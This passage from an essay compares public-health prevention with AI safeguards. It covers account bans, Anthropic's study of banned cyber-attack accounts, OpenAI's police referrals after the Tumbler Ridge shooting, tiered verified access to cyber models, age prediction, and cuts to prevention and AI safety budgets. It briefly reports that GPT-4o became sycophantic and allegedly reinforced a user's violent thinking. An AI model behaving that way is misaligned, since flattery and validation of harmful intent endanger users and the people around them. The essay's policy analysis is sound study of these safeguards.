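The appeals are a little more informative. The 42,000 reversals are only 0.4% of the bans, but the error rate could be higher because only about 3.5% of the banned accounts led to an appeal. If the unappealed bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 1.2 million bans were mistakes. The real number is probably much lower, since people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, though some people with a good case will also have given up. The success rate of appeals more than tripled in the latest period, so the extra bans may have been less accurate than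 the earlier ones.

Even a perfectly accurate count of banned accounts would be a poor measure of harm prevented. The count can rise because enforcement increases, just as drink-driving arrests rise when police set up more checkpoints as well as when more people drive drunk. Accounts also differ greatly in how much harm they can do. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes a single subscriber who used Claude to build a surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic judged this person to be a consultant working with Mali's state intelligence service. That account and a spare account that never sent a harmful message each add one to the total.

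A ban prevents only the harm that the user would have gone on to do and could not do some other way. No company publishes an estimate of this harm. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists government requests for data and 126,597 child-safety reports for the first half of 2026, but no total for bans.

### What Anthropic learned from 832 banned accounts

Studying a few accounts in detail can be more useful than counting millions. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) summarises a study of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic chose accounts for which it had enough detail about what the users had done, so they are not a random sample of its bans.

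The largest group, 560 accounts or 67%, had used Claude to write malware, a step in preparing an attack. Only 54 (6.5%) had used it to move deeper into a network they had already broken into. Anthropic gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's threat profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru, Moix and Klein acknowledge in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) that better detection may account for part of that rise, and that the score measures how concerning a case is but does not predict whether an attack would succeed.

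The biggest problem they found for a high-risk strategy is that the usual warning signs are weak. A user's technical skill and the number of different attack techniques they tried each had a correlation of less than 0.3 with the rest of the risk score, where 1 would be a perfect match. The least skilled users had tried about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. A state-sponsored spying campaign that Anthropic disrupted in late 2025 got the maximum score of 100, but it had used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users. It stood out because the attackers had built software around Claude that let it carry out many stages of the attack with little human direction. Ranking accounts by the number of techniques they tried would have placed this one among the medium-risk users.

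Moving around inside a compromised network was the best single sign of a dangerous user, but the 54 accounts that did this averaged a score of only 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. The sign is also getting weaker as less skilled users hand such tasks to the model.

Anthropic has used the findings to update the classifiers that check everyone's requests. On its most capable models, it now also blocks some requests as they arrive, such as requests for help developing ransomware, no matter who sends them. These changes may be the most valuable result of the bans, because closing 832 accounts stops at most 832 users, while what Anthropic learned from those accounts can help it stop people it has never identified.

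### When a ban is not enough

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for activity related to gun violence. Staff reviewed it, banned it, and decided not to tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then died by suicide. The victims were two members of the attacker's family, and five pupils and a staff member at a nearby secondary school.

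In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI vice-president O'Leary (2026) wrote that the reviewers had not seen credible and imminent planning, which OpenAI then required before contacting the police. O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who return, but discovered the attacker's second account only after the attacker's name became public.

The high-risk strategy partly worked. The test detected a true case, reviewers confirmed it, and the company acted. But a ban removes one tool without changing the person's intentions. Of OpenAI's options, only a referral to the police could have brought in someone able to deal with the person, and it is unproven whether the police could have prevented the attack.

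OpenAI has since relaxed its criteria, so staff can refer a case to the police even if the user never mentions a target, a method or a date. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the June 2025 account under the new rules. Looser criteria will catch more real attackers but, because attackers are so rare, will also send the police to more people who would never have hurt anyone.

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports the first count under these rules. OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users, so 200 referrals in three months is about one for every six million users. OpenAI gave no baseline, so outsiders can't tell whether this is a rise. They would also need figures on what the police found to tell whether the referrals did any good. OpenAI plans to publish regular reports from early 2027.

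The lawsuits over the attack, 37 by victims, families and school staff and one by the provincial government, concern both strategies. The plaintiffs criticize OpenAI's high-risk measures, alleging that it was negligent in not reporting a user it had identified as dangerous. They also criticize the default that every user got, alleging that GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, accepted and reinforced violent thinking. OpenAI says the conversations fell below its threshold for a referral, and the courts have not yet ruled on either claim.

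The Korean lawyer 정 (2026) points out in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯* that a company that screens conversations may take on more legal responsibility than one that doesn't, because it knew of the danger. If courts rule that way, some companies could decide that it is safer to screen less.

### Verified access for the low-risk few

Bans depend on finding the few dangerous users. In cybersecurity, OpenAI also tries to identify a small low-risk group. It announced in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026) that stricter safeguards would apply to everyone, as a population-wide measure, and that people who proved their identity could have them relaxed.

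A request often looks the same whoever sends it. OpenAI's example is "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer fixing a website or from a thief with a stolen copy of it. If the model agrees, it may help the thief, but refusing would fail the programmer. Information about the sender can distinguish the two when their requests are identical.

OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak. As OpenAI describes it on its help page, there are three levels.

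| Level | Who can get it | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Everyone | Nothing: the usual safeguards apply, with no access to specialised cyber models |
| Daybreak Blue | Verified individuals and organisations doing authorised defensive work | Fewer refusals on some general models, such as GPT-6 Sol, but not on the newest, such as GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations, after stronger checks | Fewer refusals on more models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and access to models trained for cyber work |

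OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates an earlier version of these levels with a publicly known flaw in a web framework. The ordinary model refused to write code to exploit the flaw and offered a scanner to check for vulnerable versions. The same model wrote a working exploit for a verified user to run in a test setting. Only the specialised model, for the most closely vetted users, would try the exploit on a live server.

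OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of requests for advanced attack techniques. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while the specialised model available through Red completed 95.0%. Blue access therefore hardly changes how the model treats the riskiest requests. It is meant to help with ordinary defensive work, which OpenAI's filters would otherwise sometimes block by mistake.

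A verified account is worth stealing, so OpenAI also has rules about how account holders sign in. Individuals need a paid plan, extra account security and at least one physical security key, a small device that must be present at sign-in. Existing individual users had until 1 October 2026 to comply. Someone whose setup stops meeting the rules can lose access and may have to verify their identity again.

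### Why it is easier to look for the low-risk

Suppose 10,000 people apply for verified access and 100 of them are attackers. The check rejects 90% of the attackers and 10% of the honest applicants. (These numbers are invented, and real attackers may be rarer or better at passing.) It approves 8,910 honest people and 10 attackers, so 99.9% of those approved are honest. If a company used the same check to decide which of these people to ban, it would ban 90 attackers and 990 honest people, so only 8% of its bans would be correct.

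The test makes the same mistakes in both cases, but the 990 honest people lose their accounts if the company bans them and keep the same service as everyone else if it declines to verify them. An imperfect test is therefore much more acceptable for verified access than for bans, as long as the default service is good enough.

The most harmful mistakes are approving the 10 attackers. Each gets a more helpful model than before, and with Red access the difference could be very large, which is presumably why OpenAI restricts Red to organisations and monitors its use. Proof of identity is also only weak evidence of intent, since even a qualified security professional can turn to crime. Verification probably helps partly by deterring people, since someone who has given their real name is easier to trace.

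The checks sometimes fail. OpenAI says on its troubleshooting page that it found a technical problem in its verification process, removed access from the affected Blue users and asked them to apply again, without guaranteeing approval. Support staff cannot overturn a failed verification, and the programme is not open in every region, so some honest defenders will always be limited to default access.

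In April 2026, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* announced an expansion of trusted access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The company argued that it should rely on objective checks, which it can increasingly automate, rather than decide case by case "who gets to defend themselves". Automated checks are sensible at that scale, but they also give attackers a fixed test to prepare for. OpenAI has published no figures on how many approved users later misused their access.

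### From checking accounts to checking requests

When OpenAI introduced these safeguards, it could switch a developer's requests to GPT-5.2, an older and less capable model, if their work looked suspicious. Developers could get the better model back by joining Trusted Access. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page says the company plans to move from account-level to request-level checks in most cases and wants very few users to need verification.

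This would shift much of the work from the high-risk strategy back to the population strategy. A security researcher who once asked something alarming would get normal service on the next question. In OpenAI's coding app, even verified users now get standard safeguards by default and have to switch on the reduced ones.

Some dangers only show up over time, so checks on individual requests can miss them. The most dangerous users Anthropic banned differed from the rest mainly in how they combined steps that each looked ordinary. Companies will probably need to use request checks for most decisions and review the whole account for the few that look worst.

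### Age prediction, alerts and crisis lines

Measures for vulnerable users try to identify people who need protection, and OpenAI's largest effort concerns age. Teenagers who give their real age get extra safeguards automatically. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026) announced a system to find those who don't. It estimates age from signals such as the general topics a user discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. Users it classifies as under 18 get a version with less graphic violence, no romantic or sexual role-play and less content about extreme dieting, among other limits. Rijo reports that teenagers will also stop getting practical details about weapons, even when they show no sign of violent intent.

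Teenagers are far more common among users than attackers are, so the base rate is much less of an obstacle to identifying them. Wrongly placing an adult in the teenage version also does less harm than a ban. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the adult keeps the account and can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document. A separate company, Persona, checks these and deletes them within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate.

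TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that the system has put some adults in the teenage version, and that they resent having to give up privacy to get out. The number of such complaints doesn't measure how many teenagers the system misses, because a 15-year-old mistaken for an adult loses the protection and has no reason to complain.

Parental controls, which OpenAI introduced in autumn 2025, let parents link their account to their child's and change some settings, but not read the conversations. If the system and human reviewers detect signs of acute distress, which OpenAI expects to be rare, they may alert the parent by email, text message or notification. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* doubts that many teenagers will agree to link their accounts. Those with the most to hide from their parents may be the least likely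 to agree, just as people at high risk did not attend the health checks. In April 2026, OpenAI said it would soon let adult users name a trusted contact, whom it could notify if the user seemed to need support.

OpenAI also switches some users to a different model. Suspected hackers get a weaker one, and in September 2025 OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying and which, it says, follow safety guidelines more consistently. These switches don't depend on the user's cooperation, so they avoid the problem of low uptake. If the system sends a conversation to a reasoning model by mistake, the main drawback is probably a slower answer. For people at immediate risk, ChatGPT also gives contact details for local crisis lines and, in the most serious cases, tells them to seek emergency help.

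There is very little evidence that any of these measures improves outcomes for people. OpenAI's published results on distress concern the quality of the model's answers. In its April account of its safety measures, the company did not report how many alerts parents have received or how many led to help. The effect of showing a crisis line's number is even harder to evaluate, because the company usually cannot know whether the user called.

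Few people die by suicide even in high-risk groups, so a trial of alerts or trusted contacts would need thousands of people at real risk to detect an effect on deaths. It could more easily measure whether users reached a counsellor or told a friend. Companies could pool their results, but Saltz and Leibowicz find that they work largely in isolation, partly because of legal worries and competition. Laws such as California's SB 243 have begun to regulate how chatbots handle suicide risk.

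### New users, new accounts and other models

Rose's objection that a high-risk strategy never ends applies well to these measures. A company has to estimate the age of each new user, verify each new security researcher and keep looking for offenders among new accounts. Anthropic's half-yearly ban counts give no sign that bans will eventually become unnecessary.

Bans also fail when people open new accounts, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did, so companies look for links between accounts. In November 2026 OpenAI limited how many paid accounts could share a device or payment card, according to 机器之心. Such a limit is a default safeguard that supports bans by making it harder for banned people to return.

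A ban does not stop someone from using another company's model. According to OpenAI's February 2026 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, malicious users seldom keep to one platform and may use different AI models at different stages of an operation. Losing one account may therefore only delay them. No one can ban a person who runs a downloaded model. In February, OpenAI expected that many models with strong cyber abilities would soon be widely available, some with open weights.

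Banning each user immediately after their first offence could have prevented at most 45% of the sexualised images in the study of Grok. If banned users would still have made half of those images by returning under a new name or switching to another image generator, the figure falls to about 23%. It could be lower still, because the most active offenders have the strongest reason to carry on.

However, a banned user who moves to another model may find it less capable, and an attacker who has built software around one model has to adapt it to the new one. Companies can also make moving harder by warning each other. Anthropic, for example, says it shares technical indicators and findings about malicious users with partners in government and industry. Such cooperation makes bans harder to evade, much as a common tax rate makes it harder to avoid cigarette tax by buying elsewhere.

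Vulnerable users can also switch services. A teenager who dislikes the restricted version can try a chatbot with fewer safeguards, and so can an adult who fears an alert.

Some of these measures intrude on privacy more than the screening of conversations already does. Age prediction draws conclusions from the habits of adults who have nothing to do with child safety. Verified defenders give up even more privacy. OpenAI has warned that organisations with zero data retention, under which it keeps no record of their requests, may have limited access to its most permissive cyber models because it wants to be able to see what those models are doing.

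## Why prevention budgets are cut first

Quitlines, health checks and staff who review flagged AI accounts need money every year, so someone has to keep deciding to pay for them. People who work in public health often complain that prevention is the first thing governments cut when money is short. The record in England and the United States mostly supports this complaint, though prevention is not the only thing they cut.

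### England: more for hospitals, less for prevention

Councils in England have run most local preventive services since 2013. They pay for these services from a public health grant. Central government sets the grant, and councils may spend it only on public health. It covers help with quitting smoking, sexual health clinics, drug and alcohol treatment, and health visitors for babies. A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Public Health* compares the grant with the budget of NHS England, which pays for most treatment.

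| Year | Change in NHS England's funding | Change in the public health grant |
|---|---|---|
| 2016/17 | +5.5% | −2.2% |
| 2017/18 | +3.6% | −2.5% |
| 2018/19 | +4.6% | −2.6% |
| 2019/20 | +7.8% | −2.6% |

Over the four years, NHS funding grew by about 23% and the grant shrank by about 10%. *Where does the NHS money go?* (Gainsbury and Julian, 2024) finds that, after inflation, spending on patient care rose by 20% between 2016/17 and 2022/23, while the grant fell by 21% despite rising briefly during the pandemic. The Health Foundation's *Investing in the public health grant* (2025) puts the fall per person at 26% between 2015/16 and 2025/26.

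The grant for 2026–27 is £4.404 billion. The official circular, *Public health ring-fenced grant financial year 2026 to 2027*, counts money for smoking and drug services that used to come separately as part of the grant. The King's Fund's *Measuring a moving target* attributes most of the large apparent increase to this change, and predicts that the grant will stay below its 2016–17 value in real terms.

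Prevention did worst, but other services also did badly. Gainsbury and Julian found that community health services, such as district nursing, grew by only about 0.5% a year, and that funding for dentistry, pharmacy and optometry fell. The money went mainly to hospitals, ambulances and mental health care. The grant also pays for a good deal of what Rose would have called high-risk work, and focusing on the people at greatest risk did not protect that work from cuts. Of the £3.9 billion for 2025/26, about £0.8 billion was for adults with drug and alcohol problems, and the Health Foundation estimates that spending on them had fallen by a quarter in ten years.

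### The tobacco settlement

American states had an unusually good chance to pay for prevention. In 1998 the big cigarette makers settled the states' lawsuits by agreeing to annual payments worth an estimated $246 billion over the first 25 years. Education Week's *Spending on Anti-Smoking Education Slips* (2004) reports that the governors unanimously resolved in 1999 to spend "a significant portion" on help with quitting, health care, education and children's programmes. The settlement did not oblige them to keep that promise.

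By the 2002 financial year, the states were spending $749.7 million a year on tobacco prevention. Two years later, they had cut this by more than a quarter. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Total State Tobacco Prevention Spending* shows that spending recovered to $717.2 million in 2008, then fell to $456.7 million in 2012. Both falls followed recessions, when states collected less tax. Spending in 2026, at $728.6 million, is still below the 2002 level, even before adjusting for inflation.

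*Broken Promises to Our Children*, from the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, reports that states will collect $21.7 billion from the tobacco settlement and tobacco taxes in 2026 and spend 3.4% of it on prevention. The CDC recommends that states spend $3.3 billion in total, and only Maine spends its recommended share. The campaign advocates for more prevention spending, but its totals are easy to check against state budgets.

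Even a programme with good results can be cut. Washington State's health department credited its anti-smoking programme with preventing 13,000 premature deaths and saving $5 in hospital costs for every $1 spent. The state almost eliminated the programme in 2011, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Report finds deep decline in funds for smoking prevention* (2011).

### An office with a budget and no working staff

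The CDC's Office on Smoking and Health passed most of its $240 million budget to the states, advised them on policy and supported their quitlines. It also ran Tips From Former Smokers, a national advertising campaign in which people disabled by smoking told their stories. In April 2025 the Trump administration laid off the office's staff as part of wider federal layoffs. Soon afterwards the CDC told states they would not receive their annual tobacco-control funding, and New York, Texas and North Carolina, among others, cut their own tobacco-control staff. The advertisements went off the air around September 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Efforts to help smokers quit stall under Trump* (2026).

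ABC News' *CDC's new director is pressed to do something about its zombie programs* (2026) reports that Congress has restored the office's funding, allocating $246 million this year, and that a law passed in January requires the health department to keep enough staff for the work that statutes mandate. The law does not specify how many. The office's employees remain on paid leave while lawsuits over the layoffs continue. In October the staff union said that all the office's programmes were on hold or run by contractors, according to ABC News' *CDC lags in hiring behind other health agencies after DOGE cuts* (2026).

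Emily Hilliard, a health department spokesperson, said the CDC "remains committed to tobacco prevention and control" through outreach, education and surveillance. The agency has offered states $40 million to show old advertisements, compared with the usual $65 million.

The evidence that prevention was singled out is mixed. By the union's count, new hires in 2026 equalled 16.5% of the staff lost at the CDC, 34% at the National Institutes of Health, 39% at the Food and Drug Administration and 131.7% at the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance schemes that pay for treatment. This fits the complaint that treatment comes first, but an agency that lost few people can replace them easily. The administration also reversed some cuts to prevention, including drastic ones at the CDC's workplace safety institute.

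### What happened to smoking afterwards

Researchers have tried to measure what happens when a state stops paying, and the results are less clear than campaigners suggest.

The most detailed study concerns Florida, which launched a campaign called "truth" in 1998 to keep teenagers from smoking. Within a few years the state had cut the programme's budget from $78 million to $7.1 million, and in 2003 it cut it to $1 million. *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use* (Dietz, Westphal and colleagues, 2010) used telephone surveys of about 1,800 people aged 12 to 17. Smoking fell by 31.3% while the campaign ran and by another 14.6% between 2001 and 2004, after the advertisements had stopped. Between 2004 and 2006, it rose by 21.2% among those aged 16 and over.

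Dietz and colleagues suggest that teenagers who had seen the campaign kept avoiding cigarettes, and that smoking rose once they had grown up and younger people had replaced them in the surveys. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The rise was significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for change in one direction. A two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.11. The study also had no comparison state.

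*Did youth smoking behaviors change before and after the shutdown* (2009) compared 3,636 young people in Minnesota with 605 in six other Midwestern states from 2000 until 2005, two years after Minnesota closed its youth programme. Smoking trends did not differ between Minnesota and the other states, either while the programme ran or after it closed. However, teenagers who were younger when they encountered the programme smoked less at 16 than older groups had. The researchers say that flaws in the programme, other tobacco measures or the limits of their design could explain the lack of difference between states. If Florida's delay is typical, two years was also too soon to see an effect. In Massachusetts, a 92% cut preceded a large rise in illegal sales to minors, according to HealthDay's *State Cuts in Anti-Smoking Efforts Raise Teens' Risk*.

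The end of the Tips advertisements had a quicker effect on quitlines. Quit for Life, which runs quitlines in 19 states, received 25% fewer calls in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Calls fell by about 45% in Texas, and enrolment in counselling halved in Virginia. If a quarter fewer people quit through quitlines nationally, there would be at most about 44,000 fewer quitters a year, or less than 0.2% of American smokers. But most people who quit because of an advertisement never call. A survey linked the campaign to a million successful attempts between 2012 and 2018, or about 140,000 a year, though this is an association and some of those people would have quit anyway.

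A governor who closed a programme like Florida's would therefore have seen teenage smoking go on falling for several years.

### Saving people nobody can name

The people saved by prevention usually cannot be identified, so they cannot defend its budget. Washington State calculated that its programme had prevented 13,000 deaths, but it could not identify the people who would have died. Economists call such people "statistical lives". Patients waiting for an operation are identifiable, and they and their doctors can complain. Masters, Anwar and colleagues (2017), in *Return on investment of public health interventions*, apply Rose's prevention paradox to elections, arguing that the gains look too small and uncertain to each voter to change how anyone votes. They did not test this theory.

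Councils' spending on children comes close to a test of whether prevention is cut first, because the same departments pay for help that keeps families out of trouble and for the care of children already in danger. The King's Fund, citing an analysis by the Institute for Government, reports that preventive spending fell from £4.2 billion in 2009–10 to under £900 million in 2023–24, even though total spending on children's services rose in real terms. Councils had to respond to children in acute need, and they paid for it by cutting help for families who were not yet in crisis.

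Advertisers have found one way around the problem. The Tips campaign showed people harmed by smoking speaking on camera. One was a woman who died two days after filming, and the ad announced her death on a black screen. But the campaign could not show the people who quit in time to avoid such harm.

### Savings that arrive late, in another budget

Masters and colleagues note that policymakers typically plan three to five years ahead, while the largest returns on prevention came over 10 to 20 years. Others think the wait is shorter. *Payment mechanisms to improve prevention spending in health care settings* cites research in which most of the benefits of public health spending appeared after five years and nearly all after eight, which is still longer than most ministers stay in one job.

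The savings also tend to go to someone other than the funder. When a council pays to help a smoker quit, the NHS saves on hospital care. Preschool programmes for poor families return money mainly through higher earnings and less crime, so a health department that counted only health benefits would undervalue them. Masters and colleagues call this the "cross-sector flow problem".

Sometimes only a small part of the gain from prevention comes early, as with tobacco taxes. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids estimates that if every state raised its tax by $1.50 a pack, long-term health care costs would fall by $14.3 billion. Only $363 million of that would be savings in the first five years for Medicaid, which states help to fund. But the tax would bring in more than $6 billion in the first year, so the delay in savings can't explain why so many states keep it low. Some prevention also brings benefits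 quickly. An Australian programme to prevent falls among older people produced benefits of about 20 times its cost within 18 months.

### A budget line that is legal to cut

English law requires councils to protect children at risk and to care for adults who qualify for support. Councils have far more freedom over how much to spend on stop-smoking services or youth centres. It is therefore hard to tell whether their spending on children reflects which children officials could see or which ones the law obliged them to help, because children in crisis were both.

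A rule can protect a budget even without an emergency. The NHS in England has an "investment standard" that requires mental health funding to grow faster than other funding. Gainsbury and Julian found that it did, by 5.3% a year in real terms, and mental health's share of spending rose from 8% to just over 9%. Prevention has no such rule. Its grant is ring-fenced, which limits what councils can spend it on but not how far ministers can cut it. Councils do not always follow these limits. Byworth (2026), in *How to deliver on the shift from sickness to prevention*, cites a finding that Barking and Dagenham Council had misused nearly £2 million of its grant.

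The American smoking office shows that a law ordering spending is weak if the people who must carry it out do not want to. The law provides for the office and Congress has funded it, but its staff are at home.

### The industry on the other side

Tobacco companies spend more than $8.6 billion a year on marketing in the United States, nearly 12 times what states spend on prevention, and they also lobby. Rutgers University's *Tobacco Companies Flooded Federal Comment Process That Stalled Menthol Cigarette Ban* reports that more than 90% of nearly 250,000 public comments on proposed federal rules were form letters, and that nearly half of those letters contained industry material. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a $5 million donation from the cigarette maker Reynolds American, and a lunch with Donald Trump days before the government announced a policy favourable to flavoured e-cigarettes.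 The newspaper found no definitive evidence that donations led to the end of the Tips campaign.

States have their own financial interest in cigarette sales because they share in the income. *Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) Spending and Tobacco Control Efforts* found that states with larger settlement payments had weaker tobacco control, and suggested that legislatures may have diverted the money. The link could have other causes, such as heavier smoking in the states that received the most money.

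Lobbying is unlikely to be the main cause of cuts to prevention in general. The CDC programmes that lost their staff in 2025 also included those for epilepsy, sickle cell disease and Alzheimer's disease, from which no industry profits. In England the largest estimated cut was to sexual health services, at 32%. Lobbying better explains weak taxes and stalled bans, where a company can say exactly how much it would lose.

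### What prevention returns

Cutting prevention would be absurd if it paid back 14 times its cost, which is roughly what Masters and colleagues report. They combined 52 studies from rich countries and found a median return on investment (the benefit minus the cost, divided by the cost) of 14.3. The median was 4.1 for local programmes and 27.2 for national ones.

These figures are much less reliable than they look. The returns ranged from −21 for vaccinating healthy workers against flu to 221 for controlling lead paint, and the studies with extreme results tended to be of lower quality. The median for laws and taxes was 46.5, but it comes from two estimates in one American paper, for a tax on sugary drinks and for ending a tax break on advertising unhealthy food to children. Returns on tobacco programmes were only about 2. Studies that find no benefit are also less likely to be published.

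Much also depends on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which economists reduce the value of future benefits. At 3%, £100 of benefit in 20 years is worth about £55 today, and at 10% only £15. The studies used rates from 0 to 10%.

Many of the returns on prevention are not cash either. Some studies put a price on health itself, and treatment also looks good by that method. Masters and colleagues value a year of healthy life at £60,000 and put the NHS's cost of producing one at £13,000, which gives a return of (60,000 − 13,000) ÷ 13,000, or about 3.6 (the paper prints 3.16). The median return for local prevention is barely higher, although many of the prevention studies counted only medical savings and so probably understate the benefit.

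Comparing the health that each pound buys avoids most of these problems. The Health Foundation cites research finding that public health spending in England produces an extra year of good health for £3,800, compared with £13,500 for NHS spending. *Quantifying the case for prevention* gives a more conservative estimate of 206,398 such years for £1 billion, or about £4,800 each. The Health Foundation estimates that restoring the grant to its 2015/16 value would cost about £1 billion a year. On these figures, that money would buy between 206,000 and 263,000 years of good health, compared with about 74,000 if the NHS spent it. The gain from so large an increase would probably be smaller than this, because the most effective uses of the money would come first.

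Prevention that costs £3,800 per year of good health gained is good value, but it still has to be funded. *Making the economic case for prevention*, a paper on Wales, warns against assuming that prevention will save money, since successful programmes need resources too. Advocates who promise savings may make the next cut easier, because a finance minister who funded prevention to empty hospital beds has a reason to stop if the beds stay full.

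Some cuts may also do little harm. Byworth reports, as a sign of neglect, that nearly half of councils limit how many NHS Health Checks they will pay for. But in the trials of general health checks, people who were invited died at the same rate as people who were not.

### Safety teams at AI companies

AI companies also have prevention budgets but seldom publish them, so the public record is mostly announcements and news reports about particular teams. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to Superalignment, a new group to study how to control AI systems more capable than people. It dissolved the group in May 2024 after both its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI replied that it was spreading the group's work across its research teams.

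Microsoft laid off an ethics and society team in early 2023, the newsletter Platformer reported that March. The team had already shrunk from about 30 people to seven. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, and said in 2024 that its staff working on responsible AI had grown from 350 to more than 400. A company can therefore expand its total responsible AI staff even as it closes one team, so readers can't infer the overall trend from news of a closure.

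The largest documented cut was at X. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, found in January 2024 that X had reduced its trust and safety staff worldwide by 30% since Elon Musk bought the company, and its safety engineers by 80%. The same month, X announced plans to hire 100 content moderators in Texas. These figures don't show that X cut safety first, because Musk had told the BBC that the company's whole workforce had fallen from just under 8,000 to about 1,500, also roughly 80%.

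Governments also pay for some of this work. Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute in 2023, and Congress gave the American institute up to $10 million for 2024. In 2025 both governments dropped "safety" from the names, making the British body the AI Security Institute and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Renaming an institute does not cut its budget, but these changes, like those at the smoking office, illustrate that an institution can survive while its work changes.

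The causes of public health cuts probably apply to AI companies unevenly, though nobody seems to have studied this. An attack that a model's refusal prevented leaves no more trace than a cancer that never developed. In public health, industry lobbies against prevention that a government pays for, whereas an AI company both pays for prevention and bears any loss of users. On the other hand, a company can face lawsuits from identifiable victims. OpenAI relaxed its rules on contacting the police after the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, and it might not have acted as quickly in response to an estimate of expected deaths.

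### Is a safeguard built into a model harder to cut?

A safety measure built into a model probably lasts through budget cuts for as long as the model stays in use. No study has compared such measures with programs that need continuing work, but public health offers a rough parallel. Masters and colleagues note that vaccinations and new taxes often need only a single action, while health promotion needs continuing effort. The Tips antismoking advertisements stopped within months of the layoffs, but cigarette taxes stayed the same because lowering them would have required a vote.

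A model trained not to confirm delusions would keep behaving that way even if everyone who trained it left, and the company would have to do extra work to remove the behaviour. If the staff who review flagged accounts left, unreviewed cases would start piling up the same day, though hardly any users would know.

But the advantage ends with the next model, which needs its own training and testing by specialists who are on the payroll like other staff. The harm from losing them would appear only after a later release, much as teenage smoking in Florida kept falling for years without the campaign. They may even be easier to dismiss because the safeguards they built keep working without them.

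Classifiers fall in between, because they run without staff but use computing power on every request. Anthropic's newer system adds far less computing than its earlier one, so a company looking for savings has much less reason to switch it off. Lowering a safeguard's running costs may protect it from budget cuts better than any promise to keep funding it.

A default can also weaken without any cut. GPT-4o became more sycophantic in April 2025, and that did not require dismissing a safety team. One possible protection, based on the mental health investment standard, is a rule with a number that outsiders can check. For an AI model, this might be a minimum score on a published test before release. A rule that only required a company to have a safety team could end up like the smoking office, with a team that exists on paper but nobody doing the work.

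## Who should bear the cost: severity, fairness and the case for combining both

The break-even rule compares how much harm two safeguards prevent, but it doesn't settle who should bear the drawbacks. A default safeguard slightly burdens everyone, including the many people who would never have caused or suffered harm, while an account-level measure heavily burdens a few people, some of whom will have done nothing wrong. People who agree on all the numbers can still disagree about which is fairer.

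### When restricting everyone is justified

The case for restricting everyone is strongest when a single misuse could kill many people. Suppose 10 million people use a model for biology, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that one of them uses it to kill 10,000 people. (These numbers are invented.) The expected toll is 10 deaths a year, all caused by someone nobody can identify in advance. If refusing a certain kind of request from everyone halved the chance of an attack, it would save five lives a year on average. If the worst misuse could kill only 10 people, the same refusal would save an average of one life every 200 years, while legitimate users would lose just as much.

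*Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, a post by Anderljung and Hazell for the research organisation GovAI, divides misuse into three stages in which someone gains access to a capability, uses it to cause harm, and then faces the consequences. With sexual deepfakes, a developer can stop its model from making the images, a social network can stop them from spreading, and a court can punish the person responsible. Earlier interventions tend to block more ordinary use, which Anderljung and Hazell call the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff". For example, a model that refused to write anything about violence would also refuse to help with a war novel.

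They therefore prefer to act at the later stages where that works. In their view, restricting the capability itself is most justified when some or all of three conditions hold:

- The potential harm is especially large compared with the benefits of use.
- Measures at the later stages achieve too little by themselves.
- The developer can restrict access without affecting many legitimate users.

Help with making a pandemic pathogen clearly meets the first two conditions, because arresting the attacker does not stop the outbreak. Verified access makes the third easier to meet, since scientists with a good reason can get the capability back. Anderljung and Hazell's example of a targeted restriction is a developer that monitors outputs and adjusts the access of users who repeatedly produce inappropriate content. That is an account-level measure, so their framework already combines the two strategies.

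The hardest number to estimate is the chance of an attack. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, propose asking whether a system can help with a particular misuse at all, how well it does so, and whether anyone has used it that way. For a catastrophe, evidence of actual use would come too late. Evidence about whether a system can help is also uncertain, because a model that fails a test may succeed with a better prompt or extra tools. If the chance in the example were 1 in 10,000, the refusal would save one life every two years, and inconveniencing 10 million people would be much harder to defend.

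### Using the time before a capability spreads

Restrictions on a hosted model also do little once people can download an equally capable one. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that this makes it unrealistic to keep dangerous capabilities from bad actors indefinitely. She was responding to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted governments and companies to track advanced chips, guard the weights of dangerous models and build in safeguards against misuse.

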